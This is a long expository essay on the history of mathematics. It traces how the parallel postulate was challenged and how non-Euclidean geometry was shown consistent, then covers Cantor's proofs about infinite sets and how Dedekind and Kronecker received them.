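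According to Euclid's fifth postulate, if a line crosses two others and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, the two lines will meet on that side when extended far enough. The podcast episode *Repugnant to the nature of a straight line*, from Opinionated History of Mathematics, remarks that this sounds more like a theorem than a basic truth. John Playfair, the critic of imaginary quantities, popularised a simpler version. Its usual modern wording is that through a point not on a given line, there is exactly one line that never meets the given line.

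Euclid's other premises guarantee that, through a point not on a given line, there is at least one line that never meets the given line. Denying the parallel postulate while keeping those premises therefore means that there is more than one such line. Mathematicians now call the resulting geometry hyperbolic.

### Saccheri's search for a contradiction

Geometers tried for about two thousand years to prove the parallel postulate. According to the historian Klaus Volkert in *Géométrie non-euclidienne*, the direct proofs failed because they relied on some statement equivalent to the postulate, such as the claim that all the points at a fixed distance from a straight line form a straight line. Girolamo Saccheri, a Jesuit who taught mathematics at Pavia, tried an indirect proof. In a 1733 book whose title promised to free Euclid from every flaw, he assumed that the postulate was false and looked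 for a contradiction.

He began with a base AB, raised perpendiculars AD and BC of equal length, and joined D to C. The figure is a rectangle if Euclid's postulate holds, but even without the postulate one can prove that the two top angles are equal.

1. Triangles DAB and CBA share the side AB, have AD = BC, and have a right angle between those sides. Their third sides, the diagonals DB and CA, are therefore equal.
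2. Triangles ADC and BCD now have three matching sides, so the angle at D equals the angle at C.

The top angles are thus both right, both obtuse or both acute, and Saccheri showed that whichever case holds for one such figure holds for all of them. Right angles give Euclid's geometry. He soundly refuted the obtuse case, given Euclid's assumption that a line can be extended without limit. The acute case amounts to denying the parallel postulate, and he derived a series of correct theorems from it.

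One of these is that the angles of every triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. A short modern proof uses his figure.

1. In a triangle PQR, let M be the midpoint of PQ and N the midpoint of PR. Drop perpendiculars from P, Q and R to the line through M and N.
2. The right-angled triangles at P and Q match, because they have equal angles at M and equal longest sides. Those at P and R match in the same way. So all three perpendiculars have the same length.
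3. Q and R are therefore the top corners of one of Saccheri's figures. If the perpendicular from P lands between M and N, the two top angles consist of the triangle's angles at Q and R plus the two parts of its angle at P. (Otherwise one part has to be subtracted, with the same total.)
4. The triangle's angles add up to the same total as two acute angles, which is less than 180 degrees.

Saccheri also proved that in the acute case some lines come ever closer together without meeting. In his 33rd proposition he followed two such lines to an infinitely distant point, where he said they would merge and have a common perpendicular. Two different lines in a plane cannot be perpendicular to a third at the same point, so he declared the acute case false, calling it "repugnant to the nature of the straight line".

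Saccheri's argument for proposition 33 stops being a proof when it relies on an infinitely distant point, because neither line contains such a point. The lines approach each other but never meet, just as the sequence ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on approaches zero although every number in it is greater than zero. The right response to the proposition is therefore to object to that step in the proof.

Opinionated History of Mathematics reads "repugnant" as emotional language covering a hole in the argument. That is probably unfair to Saccheri, who had written a logic textbook. In scholastic Latin the word meant "incompatible with", so he was claiming a real contradiction, and he was mistaken. He also seems to have had doubts, because he added a second argument. It depends on showing that a curve at a fixed distance from a straight line is the same length as the line below it. In the acute case the curve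 is longer, about 1.54 times as long at a distance of 1 in the units used below. In a note he wrote that his refutation of the obtuse case was as clear as daylight, but admitted that the acute case had needed this extra result.

Later attempts ended much like Saccheri's. Verdier, in *D'Euclide à Lobatchevski*, says that mathematicians found no contradiction, only "incredible" properties that offended good sense, and rejected them for that reason. Saccheri's theorems had little influence. According to Lit2Go's *Non-Euclidean Geometry*, nobody regarded him as a forerunner of the new geometry until Eugenio Beltrami drew attention to his book in 1889.

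### Kant on space

Immanuel Kant gave philosophers a reason to think the postulate needed no proof. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he called a judgement analytic if its predicate is contained in its subject, as in "all bodies are extended", and synthetic if the predicate adds something to the subject. He called knowledge a priori if it does not depend on experience. Kant held that geometry is synthetic and a priori, although most philosophers of the time expected a priori knowledge to be analytic.

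Kant's example is the theorem about the angles of a triangle. He argues that a philosopher who analyses the concept of a triangle will never get beyond three straight lines and three angles. A geometer, however, draws a triangle, extends one side past a corner, draws a line through that corner parallel to the opposite side, and sees that the three angles together make two right angles. The drawing provides information that the concept doesn't contain. In Kant's view, the result holds for all triangles because space is the form in which human beings perceive anything outside themselves, not something they learn about from experience. Every object they can perceive must therefore conform to it.

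This example depends on the parallel postulate, since the drawing proves nothing unless the parallel line makes the angles Euclid says it does. But Kant said that the concept of a figure enclosed by two straight lines contains no contradiction, and that the figure is impossible because nobody can construct it in space. He did not claim that denying an axiom of geometry leads to a contradiction. A follower of Kant could therefore accept every theorem in Saccheri's acute case, and even the consistency of the theory, while holding that it described no possible space. A proof of consistency cannot answer this objection, because the objection is to the premise.

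Volkert says this philosophy was widespread in Germany in the second half of the nineteenth century and never had the same weight in France. He links it to a general conviction that only Euclid's geometry could apply to physical space.

### Gauss, Bolyai and Lobachevsky

Carl Friedrich Gauss came to believe that the necessity of Euclidean geometry "cannot be proved" and that geometry belongs with mechanics, not with arithmetic, according to passages quoted in Opinionated History of Mathematics. In an 1824 letter to Franz Taurinus, he called the theorems of the new geometry paradoxical but not self-contradictory, said that all his efforts to find a contradiction had failed, and asked Taurinus to keep the letter private. In January 1829 he told the astronomer Friedrich Bessel that he might never publish, because he feared "the clamour of the Boeotians", a people the Athenians used to mock as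 dull.

János Bolyai, a Hungarian army officer, had reached the same geometry independently. *Words That Bent Space* quotes his 1823 letter to his father: "from nothing I have created a new different world". His father printed the work in 1832 as an appendix to a textbook and sent it to Gauss, an old friend. Gauss replied that he could not praise it because that would be praising himself, as he had had the same ideas for decades. He called Bolyai a genius of the first order in a letter to someone else, but he said nothing in public, and Bolyai published no more mathematics.

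Nikolai Lobachevsky, a professor at Kazan in Russia, had presented his version to colleagues in 1826 and printed it in 1829 and 1830. In his geometry, a line through a point at distance x from a given line meets that line only if its angle with the perpendicular is less than Π, where tan(½Π) = e⁻ˣ in suitable units. At a distance of 0.01, Π is about 89.4 degrees, close to the 90 that Euclid's postulate requires at every distance. At 0.55, it is about 60 degrees. The two geometries therefore agree closely on small figures, and Lobachevsky proposed using triangles between stars to look for a difference.

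Margenstern (2021) reports that Lobachevsky met strong opposition from Mikhail Ostrogradsky, a leading member of the St Petersburg Academy of Sciences, and connects it with the lecture of 1826. Ostrogradsky's formal report dates from 1832 and concerns the printed work. He complained that Lobachevsky seemed to have tried to write so that nobody could understand him, and admitted that he himself had not followed most of the book. He examined two integrals and said that one was already known and the other was wrong. He concluded that the work did not deserve the Academy's attention. His objection to the second integral alleges a false step, but only in an application of the theory. He identified no other false step or premise, so his report did not refute the theory itself.

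In 1834 a reviewer signing as "S. S." attacked the same work in the St Petersburg journal *Syn Otechestva*, suggesting a title such as "Satire on Geometry". If one could imagine a triangle whose angles add up to less than two right angles, he asked, why not imagine that black is white or that a circle has four corners? He treated the apparent absurdity of the conclusion as enough to refute it. But a four-cornered circle contradicts the definition of a circle, whereas nobody had derived a contradiction from Lobachevsky's premises.

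Most mathematicians took no position on the new geometry. Lobachevsky published in Russian, French and German, including in one of the most important journals of the day, but Volkert thinks people did not read or did not understand him. Voelke (2024), in *La thèse de Louis Gérard sur la géométrie non euclidienne (1892)*, likewise says that Lobachevsky's and Bolyai's work went almost unnoticed. Interest revived when Gauss's correspondence with the astronomer Heinrich Christian Schumacher, which praised Lobachevsky highly, was published between 1860 and 1865, after Gauss's death. Praise from a famous mathematician seems to have brought the theory more readers than thirty years of published proofs had.

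### What nobody had proved before 1868

Volkert writes that for Gauss, Bolyai and Lobachevsky the consistency of the new geometry was only an empirical fact, since they had looked for a contradiction and not found one. People often tell this history as if the three had shown the geometry to be consistent and their contemporaries had refused to look. Opinionated History of Mathematics is less exact than Volkert and comes close to this version when it says that, a hundred years after Saccheri, mathematicians came to accept that the strange geometry was free of contradiction.

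They had a large body of conditional theorems. For example, if the postulate is false and Euclid's other premises hold, then the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and lines have a dividing angle that depends on distance. Anyone who followed the steps had to accept these theorems, but not that the premises were true or even consistent. Years of work without meeting a contradiction are evidence of consistency but not proof, as Frege's experience would later show.

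Lobachevsky came nearest to proving that the new geometry contains no contradiction. On a sphere of radius 1, a right-angled triangle with shorter sides a and b and longest side c obeys cos c = cos a · cos b. Lobachevsky noticed that his formulas were the spherical ones with every side multiplied by √−1. Since cos(a√−1) equals (eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ)/2, which is the length C(a) on Playfair's hyperbola, the rule becomes C(c) = C(a) · C(b). A contradiction among the new formulas would therefore produce one in spherical trigonometry, which everybody trusted. But he had not shown that the formulas satisfy all the premises of the geometry, so a contradiction could still have come from a deduction that did not use them.

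Before 1868, then, a mathematician could refuse to believe in the new geometry without contradicting any proof, and could reasonably grant its deductions while expecting somebody to find a contradiction one day. It was less reasonable to say, as the reviewer of 1834 did, that the contradiction was already obvious, and it was a mistake to treat the postulate as proved. MacTutor's *Guillaume Jules Hoüel* reports that in 1863 Hoüel, a professor at Bordeaux who did not yet know of Lobachevsky's work, wrote that so many failed attempts to prove it by eminent minds suggested they had "attacked an insoluble problem".

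### A geometry inside a disc

The Italian mathematician Beltrami published the missing argument in 1868. He began with a surface that curves like a saddle, by the same amount everywhere, and took "line" to mean the path a tightly stretched thread would follow on it. These paths obey the rules that Lobachevsky and Bolyai had found. The surface has an edge where the paths stop, but Beltrami mapped it onto part of a flat disc, where the paths appear as straight chords. Extending the map to the whole disc removes this defect. In 1871 the German mathematician Felix Klein arrived at the same disc through projective geometry, the study of properties that survive when a figure casts a shadow.

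The interpretation reads the terms of the new geometry as follows.

| Term | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| plane | the inside of a disc of radius 1, without its rim |
| point | a point inside the disc |
| line | a chord, without its two ends |
| distance from the centre | ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), where r is the ordinary distance |

Here ln is the logarithm to the base e. Suppose points A and B lie on a chord with ends P and Q, in the order P, A, B, Q. The new distance between A and B is ½ ln((PB · AQ)/(PA · BQ)), with all lengths measured in the ordinary way. Putting A at the centre gives the formula in the table. Distances along a chord add up because, for a point C beyond B, multiplying the fraction for A and B by the fraction for B and C cancels everything involving B and leaves the fraction for A and C.

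The formula stretches distances near the rim.

| r | (1 + r)/(1 − r) | New distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1.47 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 2.65 |

By the new measure, the stretch from r = 0.9 to r = 0.99 is longer than the stretch from r = 0 to r = 0.5. As r approaches 1, the new distance grows without limit, so a traveller taking equal steps by this measure would never reach the rim.

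Euclid's other premises hold in the disc. Exactly one chord passes through any two points. A line has no greatest length, because the rim is infinitely far away. Certain transformations of the disc can move any chosen point to the centre while turning chords into chords and leaving all the new distances unchanged, so one figure can be laid on another to compare them. To measure an angle, one moves its corner to the centre and uses an ordinary protractor there.

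The parallel postulate fails in the disc because more than one line through a point can miss a given line. For example, a line through the centre meets the horizontal chord half a unit above the centre inside the disc only if it is steeper than 30 degrees. Every other line through the centre misses the chord. The dividing angle is therefore 60 degrees from the perpendicular. The chord's ordinary distance from the centre is 0.5, which corresponds to a new distance of 0.55, and Lobachevsky's formula also gave 60 degrees for that distance.

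Reading "line" as "chord" and giving the other terms their meanings in the disc turns each premise of the new geometry into a theorem of Euclid's. The rules of logic do not depend on what the words mean, so every derivation remains valid under this reading, and a contradiction in the new geometry would become one in Euclid's. The new geometry is therefore consistent if Euclid's is. Hilbert later used the same method with pairs of numbers.

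So the new geometry is consistent if Euclid's is, just as Hamilton's pairs are consistent if the arithmetic of real numbers is. Nobody can prove the postulate from Euclid's other premises, either, unless those premises are inconsistent. Such a proof would apply to the disc, and would falsely show that only one chord through the centre misses the horizontal chord. Opinionated History of Mathematics compares the disc to the number 9, which is odd but not prime, and so rules out every possible proof that all odd numbers are prime.

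The podcast calls it an embarrassment that mathematicians took so long, since they could have found such an example centuries earlier. The chords are elementary, but the distance formula needs logarithms, which date from the seventeenth century, and the method requires a willingness to let "straight line" mean something else. Even in 1868 this was strange. Luigi Cremona, one of Italy's best geometers, suspected the argument was circular because it uses Euclid's geometry to establish a rival, and Beltrami held his essay back for a year. The argument is not circular, because the theorem establishes only that the rival is consistent if Euclid's geometry is, and a proof of that can use Euclid's geometry.

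### Carton's hexagon

Late in 1869, more than a year after Beltrami's essay appeared, Joseph Bertrand presented the Paris Academy of Sciences with a proof of the parallel postulate by a mathematician named Carton. Bertrand was an established mathematician. Henri Poincaré Papers' *Joseph Bertrand* lists chairs at the École polytechnique and the Collège de France, and the Academy later made him its permanent secretary. His support also mattered because, as Zerner (2019) explains in *Le règne de Joseph Bertrand (1874-1900)*, an outsider could reach the Academy's journal only through a member of the Academy.

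Hoüel replied in 1870 in *Sur l'impossibilité de démontrer par une construction plane le principe des parallèles*, first showing that Carton's proof had to be wrong. Carton used a plane figure and could not assume the postulate while proving it, so every construction he made would work equally well on Beltrami's surface. But the angles of a triangle on that surface add up to less than two right angles, and therefore no such construction can prove that they add up to exactly two.

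Hoüel then found the faulty step. Carton's proof requires a hexagon that can hold an unlimited number of equal triangles of finite size. A triangle's shortfall is the amount by which its angles add up to less than 180 degrees. When a line from one corner cuts a triangle in two, the new angles where it meets the opposite side add up to 180 degrees, so the shortfalls of the two pieces add up to the shortfall of the whole. Shortfalls add in the same way for larger figures, and area in the new geometry is proportional to shortfall. A hexagon's angles add up to 720 degrees in Euclid's geometry, so its shortfall can never reach 720 degrees. If each small triangle has a shortfall of 1 degree, the hexagon has room for fewer than 720 of them. Adding more would make its outline cross itself, so the proof fails.

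Carton and Bertrand had found no error in Beltrami. In effect, they made a premise objection, that the denial of the postulate is false, and supported it with an invalid proof. Hoüel replied with a correct step objection. He thought most such proofs failed in the same way, because their authors forgot a consequence of the denial they were trying to refute and reached a contradiction only by introducing a premise of their own.

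Bertrand may not have known of Beltrami's essay, which was in Italian and only then coming out in Hoüel's French translation. He also probably read Carton less critically because he already believed the conclusion, though the same kind of mistake had earlier deceived Adrien-Marie Legendre, who published several proofs of the postulate. Hoüel had less standing than Bertrand. Volkert points out that Hoüel worked in the provinces, outside the Academy and the great Paris schools, and thinks the authoritarian structure of French mathematics gave people like him no chance.

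Hoüel stated that his argument covers only constructions in a plane, and he left open whether a construction in three dimensions might succeed. A second memoir by Beltrami, also from 1868, had already dealt with this by replacing the disc with a ball, in any number of dimensions.

### Dodgson and Frege

*Euclid and His Modern Rivals* (1879), by Charles Dodgson, who wrote the dialogue of Achilles and the Tortoise as Lewis Carroll, is mainly a defence of Euclid as a school textbook against newer textbooks, though some accounts present Dodgson as an enemy of the new geometry. In *A New Theory of Parallels* (1888), he did try to improve on the parallel postulate by replacing it with an axiom he found more obvious. His axiom was that an equilateral four-sided figure inscribed in a circle is larger than any one of the four segments left outside it.

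Dodgson's axiom, that a square inscribed in a circle is larger than any one of the segments outside it, is plainly true for any circle that one can draw on paper. It fails in Beltrami's disc. The circle around the centre with r = 0.99 has a radius of 2.65 by the new measure. Its inscribed square has an area of about 5.2 in the matching units, and each segment outside the square has an area of about 8.3. The axiom therefore serves the same purpose as Euclid's postulate, and anyone who doubts one may doubt the other. Dodgson objected to the premise of non-Euclidean geometry, and his objection conflicts with nothing that Beltrami proved. Its weakness is that the axiom seems obvious because of experience with small circles, and the two geometries almost agree on small figures.

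Frege rejected non-Euclidean geometry more thoroughly. In an essay he left unpublished, "On Euclidean Geometry", he wrote that nobody can serve both truth and untruth. The two geometries could not both be true, and the false one should join alchemy and astrology as a historical curiosity. He had no doubt that Euclid's was true. Yet in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) he had said that one can assume the opposite of a geometric axiom and reason from it without contradiction. Like Kant, he thought this showed only that geometry is not a branch of logic.

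Frege objected to both the premise and the meaning of non-Euclidean theorems. He held that Euclid's axioms are true of space, so any premise that denies one is false. By his objection about meaning, which he also made to Hilbert, a theorem about chords in a disc proves nothing about the straight lines that Euclid's axioms describe.

Frege could say all this without denying any step of the proof. His comparison with alchemy is much harder to defend, because alchemists made false claims about metals, while a conditional theorem does not claim that space is non-Euclidean. And if the theorems are about chords, or about paths on a curved surface, then by Frege's own standards they are truths of Euclidean geometry. Hoüel had made this point in 1870, when he wrote that Lobachevsky's and Bolyai's results apply to real objects whatever hypothesis the two men started from.

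Other critics raised no actual objection. Volkert describes a flood of treatises and pamphlets in Germany, many written in defence of Kant or common sense. In 1875 the philosopher Eugen Dühring attributed non-Euclidean geometry to degenerate parts of Gauss's brain. Gauss had died twenty years earlier, but such attacks make his fear of the Boeotians look less like timidity.

### Poincaré's conventions

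Voelke says that the interpretations helped mathematicians accept the new geometry, while philosophers went on arguing until the end of the century. Henri Poincaré, who had found further interpretations, rejected the question that divided them. In 1891 he argued that the axioms of geometry are neither necessary truths, as Kant thought, nor facts of experience. If they were necessary truths, nobody could build a coherent theory that denied one of them. If they were facts of experience, measurement could overturn them, but we can measure only physical objects, such as rods and rays of light, and not the lines of geometry.

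Suppose astronomers found that the angles of one of Lobachevsky's triangles between stars added up to less than 180 degrees. They could give up Euclid's geometry, or they could keep it and conclude that light does not travel in straight lines. The observation would be consistent with either. Poincaré concluded that the axioms are conventions, or definitions in disguise, and that asking whether Euclid's geometry is true is like asking whether the metric system is true. He wrote that one geometry cannot be truer than another, only "more convenient".

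This is a direct reply to Frege's choice between truth and untruth. Two theories contradict each other only if they are about the same things. If the axioms fix what "straight line" means, Euclid and Lobachevsky use the phrase for different things and can both be right. Frege would not have accepted this, because he believed that everyone already knows what a straight line is and that axioms must be true of it. Because the disagreement is about meaning, checking Beltrami's proof again would not settle it.

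*La vérité en géométrie* (1997) examines how many mathematicians also rejected Poincaré's doctrine. Poincaré wrongly predicted that physicists would always find it easier to adjust their optics than to give up Euclidean geometry. Albert Einstein gave it up in his general theory of relativity in 1915. In a 1921 lecture, quoted by Opinionated History of Mathematics, Einstein agreed that axioms treated purely formally do not describe reality. But he added that geometry becomes a testable part of physics once one assumes that solid bodies behave like the bodies of Euclid's geometry, and that he could not have formulated his theory without this view.

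## Cantor's infinite sets: the proofs and their first readers

Lobachevsky's geometry had been in print for almost forty years before Beltrami proved it as free of contradiction as Euclid's. Georg Cantor's early readers did not have to wait, because his main results about infinite sets came with proofs that a patient reader could check in an afternoon. The obstacle was the idea of infinity itself, which Carl Friedrich Gauss had called a *façon de parler*, a figure of speech, in an 1831 letter quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The Man Who Stole Infinity*. Dauben explains in *His Mathematics and Philosophy of the Infinite* that most philosophers, theologians and mathematicians had traditionally opposed the idea of a completed infinity, which Cantor first defended in print in 1883.

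### Comparing collections by pairing

Two collections are in one-to-one correspondence if every member of each has exactly one partner in the other. Pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on matches the whole numbers with the even numbers, although the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers. One of Euclid's common notions, "the whole is greater than the part", holds for finite collections but fails for infinite ones if "the same size" means one-to-one correspondence. A reader may object to this definition of size, but the pairing is correct either way.

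An infinite collection is countable if it is in one-to-one correspondence with the whole numbers, which means its members can be listed so that each one appears after finitely many steps. The positive fractions are countable, even though there are infinitely many between any two of them. We can list those whose top and bottom add up to 2, then 3, then 4, and so on, leaving out repeats: 1/1, 1/2, 2/1, 1/3, 3/1, 1/4, 2/3, ...

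The algebraic numbers are countable too. These are the solutions of polynomial equations with integer coefficients, such as √2, which solves x² − 2 = 0. Adding an equation's degree to the absolute values of its coefficients gives a total. Only finitely many equations have any given total, and each has finitely many solutions, so one can list all the algebraic numbers by taking the totals in increasing order.

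### The diagonal argument

At a meeting in Halle in September 1891, Cantor presented a short proof that some collections are not countable. The proof concerns endless sequences of two symbols. Cantor used m and w, but 0 and 1 work equally well.

1. Take any list of such sequences: E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on.
2. Build a new sequence D. Its first symbol is the opposite of the first symbol of E₁, its second is the opposite of the second symbol of E₂, and its nth is the opposite of the nth symbol of Eₙ.
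3. D differs from E₁ in the first place, from E₂ in the second, and from Eₙ in the nth.
4. So D is not on the list.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E₂ | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E₃ | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| E₄ | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| E₅ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Putting D at the top of the list does not help, because the longer list has a new diagonal and so misses another sequence.

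Cantor's proof that any list of sequences leaves one out closely resembles Euclid's proof that any finite list of primes does. Both proofs produce the missing item. A rule for finding each symbol of each Eₙ gives a rule for finding each symbol of D, so a reader who accepts only constructive proofs can accept all four lines. Cantor's usual conclusion, that the sequences form a larger infinity than the whole numbers, goes further, because it treats all the sequences together as a finished collection with a size. Someone who denies that such a collection exists can agree that every list is incomplete and still reject the larger infinity.

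Applying the argument to real numbers takes some care, because some numbers have two expansions. In binary, 0.1000… and 0.0111… both equal one half, so D might represent a number that is already on the list in its other form. With decimals, the usual fix is to build the new number from only 4s and 5s, since any number with two decimal expansions has one that ends in endless 0s and another that ends in endless 9s.

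The proof also works for collections of any size. A sequence of 0s and 1s describes a subset of the whole numbers (a collection of some of them), with 1 meaning "in" and 0 meaning "out". Suppose each member x of any collection is paired with a subset of that collection. Let D be the subset of all members that do not belong to their own partner. D differs from each x's partner on whether x belongs, so no pairing reaches every subset. Every collection therefore has more subsets than members, so there is no largest infinity.

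### The proof of 1874

Cantor had first proved in December 1873, by a different method, that the real numbers are not countable. That proof starts with any list of different real numbers and an interval, such as the one from 0 to 1.

1. Find the first two numbers on the list that lie inside the interval, and make them the ends of a smaller interval.
2. Find the first two numbers on the list that lie strictly inside the smaller interval, and make them the ends of the next. Continue in this way.
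3. If at some point an interval has fewer than two listed numbers inside it, it contains many numbers that are not on the list, and the proof is finished.
4. Otherwise the lower ends keep rising and the upper ends keep falling. The lower ends approach a limit, which lies strictly inside every interval.
5. After n rounds, none of the first 2n numbers on the list lies inside the current interval. The limit lies inside all the intervals, so it is not on the list.

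Suppose the list consists of the fractions between 0 and 1, ordered by denominator: 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. The first interval runs from 1/3 to 1/2, the second from 2/5 to 3/7 and the third from 7/17 to 5/12. The intervals close in on √2 − 1, about 0.41421, which is not a fraction.

This example also shows that line 4 depends on the premise that numbers which keep rising but stay below some ceiling have a limit among the real numbers. The premise is false if the only numbers are fractions. In 1872, Cantor and his friend Richard Dedekind had each published a definition of the real numbers that makes it true, but a reader who rejected those definitions had a reason to stop at line 4. Cantor pointed out that his 1891 proof does not depend on irrational numbers. He may have been thinking of Leopold Kronecker, one of his former teachers in Berlin, who had lectured against such definitions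 that summer. The new proof was also simpler, and the old one could not be extended to collections of every size.

Few people noticed the importance of the 1874 paper. Its title mentioned only the algebraic numbers, and it gave the proof that they are countable before the proof that the real numbers are not. Quanta Magazine presents this as a disguise to get the paper past Kronecker, who helped edit the journal. A simpler explanation, also in the article, is that Karl Weierstrass, the Berlin professor who urged Cantor to publish, was most excited by the result on algebraic numbers.

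That result was Dedekind's. In 2025 the journalist Demian Goos found the letter of November 30, 1873, in which Dedekind sent Cantor the proof. Dedekind had also simplified Cantor's proof about the real numbers, and he wrote in a private note that both proofs had appeared "almost word for word" under Cantor's name. Historians disagree about whether to call this plagiarism. Because of it, Dedekind, who was Cantor's best reader, did not write to him for nearly three years.

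### Matching a line with a square

In January 1874 Cantor asked Dedekind whether the points of a square could be in one-to-one correspondence with the points of a line. Most of the colleagues he asked found the question strange, because they thought a point in a square obviously needed two coordinates and a point on a line only one. Cantor also expected the answer to be no, but he thought it needed a proof. On June 20, 1877 he wrote to Dedekind that the answer was yes.

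Cantor's proof interleaves decimals. *Was Cantor Surprised?* (Gouvêa, 2011) sets it out step by step. A point in a square with sides of length 1 has coordinates x and y between 0 and 1. If x = 0.abc… and y = 0.pqr…, the point's partner on the line is 0.apbqcr…. Reading alternate digits recovers x and y. Some numbers have two decimal expansions, so he always chose the one that ends in 9s, such as 0.0999… for one tenth.

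Within two days, Dedekind found a faulty step in the proof. He asked about the number 0.12010101…. Its alternate digits give y = 0.2111… and x = 0.1000…, an expansion Cantor had ruled out. Written in the permitted way, x is 0.0999…, so that point of the square maps to 0.02919191… instead. No point maps to 0.12010101… or to a great many other numbers of the same kind.

Cantor replied by postcard the next day that the objection affected "only the proof, not the content". He had matched the square with part of the line, and the line matches part of the square, such as one of its sides. He was sure that two collections are the same size if each matches part of the other, but he could not prove it. In 1883 the Swedish mathematician Gösta Mittag-Leffler, who also believed the claim, asked him whether he could prove it, according to a letter printed in Schoenflies's *Die Krisis in Cantor's mathematischem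 Schaffen* (1927). Mathematicians found proofs only later.

On June 25 Cantor sent a different proof, which replaces decimals with continued fractions. Every irrational number between 0 and 1 has exactly one expression of the form

1/(a + 1/(b + 1/(c + …)))

where a, b, c and so on are positive whole numbers that continue forever. For √2 − 1, every one of them is 2. Any endless sequence of positive whole numbers gives an irrational number, so interleaving two sequences, or separating one into two, never produces a forbidden expression. This matches pairs of irrational numbers with single irrational numbers.

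The remaining step is to match the irrational numbers between 0 and 1 with all the numbers from 0 to 1. Cantor's first method was complicated and used a curve made of infinitely many pieces. That October he found an easier one. We list the fractions from 0 to 1 as f₁, f₂, f₃, …, and take a list of irrational numbers g₁, g₂, g₃, …, such as √2/2, √2/4, √2/8, …. We then send each gₙ to g₂ₙ₋₁ and each fₙ to g₂ₙ, and leave every other number where it is. Every irrational number then has exactly one partner.

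Dedekind took longer to answer the letter of June 25, and on June 29 Cantor wrote again. Until Dedekind agreed with him, he wrote, he could only say "je le vois, mais je ne le crois pas" ("I see it, but I don't believe it"). Gouvêa argues that Cantor doubted his proof rather than the theorem, because Dedekind had just found a mistake in the previous proof and the new one was long. People often quote the line as proof that a mathematician can prove a theorem and still be unable to believe it, but four days earlier Cantor had written that he was convinced the answer was an unqualified yes, and he had already begun to draw conclusions from it about the foundations of geometry. In the June 29 letter he also explained the new proof's most awkward step in more detail.

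This reading fits the letters much better than the popular one. Cantor worried that he had missed an error, which was reasonable because he had missed one the week before.

Dedekind replied on July 2 that he had checked the proof, found no gap, and was certain that the theorem was correct. But he argued that Cantor's conclusion did not follow from it. Cantor seemed to be saying that the number of dimensions no longer meant much if one coordinate could replace two. Dedekind answered that geometers had always assumed that a change of coordinates is continuous, so that points close together stay close together. Cantor's correspondence is not continuous. Dedekind conjectured that any one-to-one correspondence between spaces of different dimension must be discontinuous, and L. E. J. Brouwer proved it in 1910.

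### What Kronecker objected to

Most accounts of Cantor's life cast Kronecker as the villain. Kronecker stated his views most clearly in lectures he gave in Berlin in the summer of 1891, a few months before his death. Boniface and Schappacher (2001) published the lectures from a student's notes in *Sur le concept de nombre en mathématique*. He wanted to base all of algebra and analysis on the whole numbers. He said that a definition must include a test for deciding, in each case, whether something falls under it. He also said that a proof by contradiction establishes something only if one can turn it at once into a positive result.

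One of Kronecker's examples concerns a ball cut into small cubes. Counting only the cubes that lie entirely inside the ball underestimates its volume, and counting every cube that touches the ball overestimates it. Both estimates are fractions, and they close in on each other as the cubes shrink. Kronecker agreed that they approach a volume, because the ball exists, but he denied that there was a number for them to approach. Most mathematicians would say the number is 4π/3 for a ball of radius 1, but Kronecker thought that calling 4π/3 a number hid many assumptions.

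As another example, suppose someone knows the decimal a only as far as 0.3333. The whole-number part of 1/a is 2 if a later digit takes a above one third, and 3 otherwise, so knowing the digits up to any fixed place may not be enough to find that whole number. Kronecker thought an irrational number needed a law that let people calculate with it, and that once they had the law, they did not need a general theory of infinite sets of fractions.

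Kronecker raised meaning objections and rule objections, none of which identifies a false step in Cantor's proofs. They apply to the 1874 proof, which needs a limit to exist, but have much less force against the diagonal argument, which gives a rule for calculating D. Cantor presented the diagonal argument only after these lectures had ended, and it appeared in print in 1892, after Kronecker's death, so Kronecker, its most famous supposed opponent, may never have considered it.

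Kronecker held his own work to the same standards. In *Kronecker's Place in History*, the mathematician Harold Edwards compares Kronecker's theory of algebraic numbers with Dedekind's. Dedekind was content to define certain infinite sets without giving a way to tell what belonged to them, whereas Kronecker built his theory around a procedure for deciding such questions. This suggests that his objection to Cantor came from a general principle rather than personal dislike.

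Much of the evidence for Kronecker's hostility is second-hand. Quanta Magazine reports that he called Cantor a "corruptor of the youth". The phrase appears in a 1927 article by Schoenflies, who says only that Kronecker's attitude must have given the impression that Cantor was one, not that Kronecker used the words. Schoenflies knew Cantor, took his side and thought Kronecker's genius had failed him on this, so he had no motive to leave out a real insult.

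According to another story in Quanta Magazine, Kronecker told Ferdinand von Lindemann that his work on π was worthless because such numbers do not exist. This story depends on Lindemann's own account. In the 1891 lectures, Kronecker was less dismissive of π, treating it as a new type of quantity that mathematicians had introduced for a purpose.

Quanta Magazine also says that Kronecker blocked Cantor's appointment in Berlin in 1883. But in a letter of January 1, 1884, which Schoenflies prints, Cantor told Mittag-Leffler that he had not remotely expected to get the post. He said he had applied partly to annoy Kronecker, who he knew would jump up as if a scorpion had stung him.

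Quanta Magazine reports that Kronecker may have tried to delay Cantor's paper on lines and squares, but any delay was short. Dedekind approved the proof in July 1877, and the paper came out in 1878. The journal's chief editor was Carl Borchardt, who had taken over in 1855 according to MacTutor's *Leopold Kronecker*. After the paper came out, Cantor stopped sending work to the journal, and in 1884 he said this was because he wanted nothing to do with Kronecker.

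Edwards overcorrects in finding little evidence of aggression and regarding Kronecker as a gentleman with strong opinions. In 1884 Mittag-Leffler told Cantor that Kronecker was very irritated with Mittag-Leffler for using Cantor's theories and called the result a "sterile generalisation". According to Schoenflies, Kronecker also wrote to the French mathematician Charles Hermite against Cantor's work. In January 1884 Kronecker was planning an article to show that the results of modern function theory and set theory had no real significance. Cantor at first welcomed the prospect of seeing the objections in print, but within days he warned Mittag-Leffler that he might stop writing for his journal, *Acta Mathematica*, if the article appeared there.

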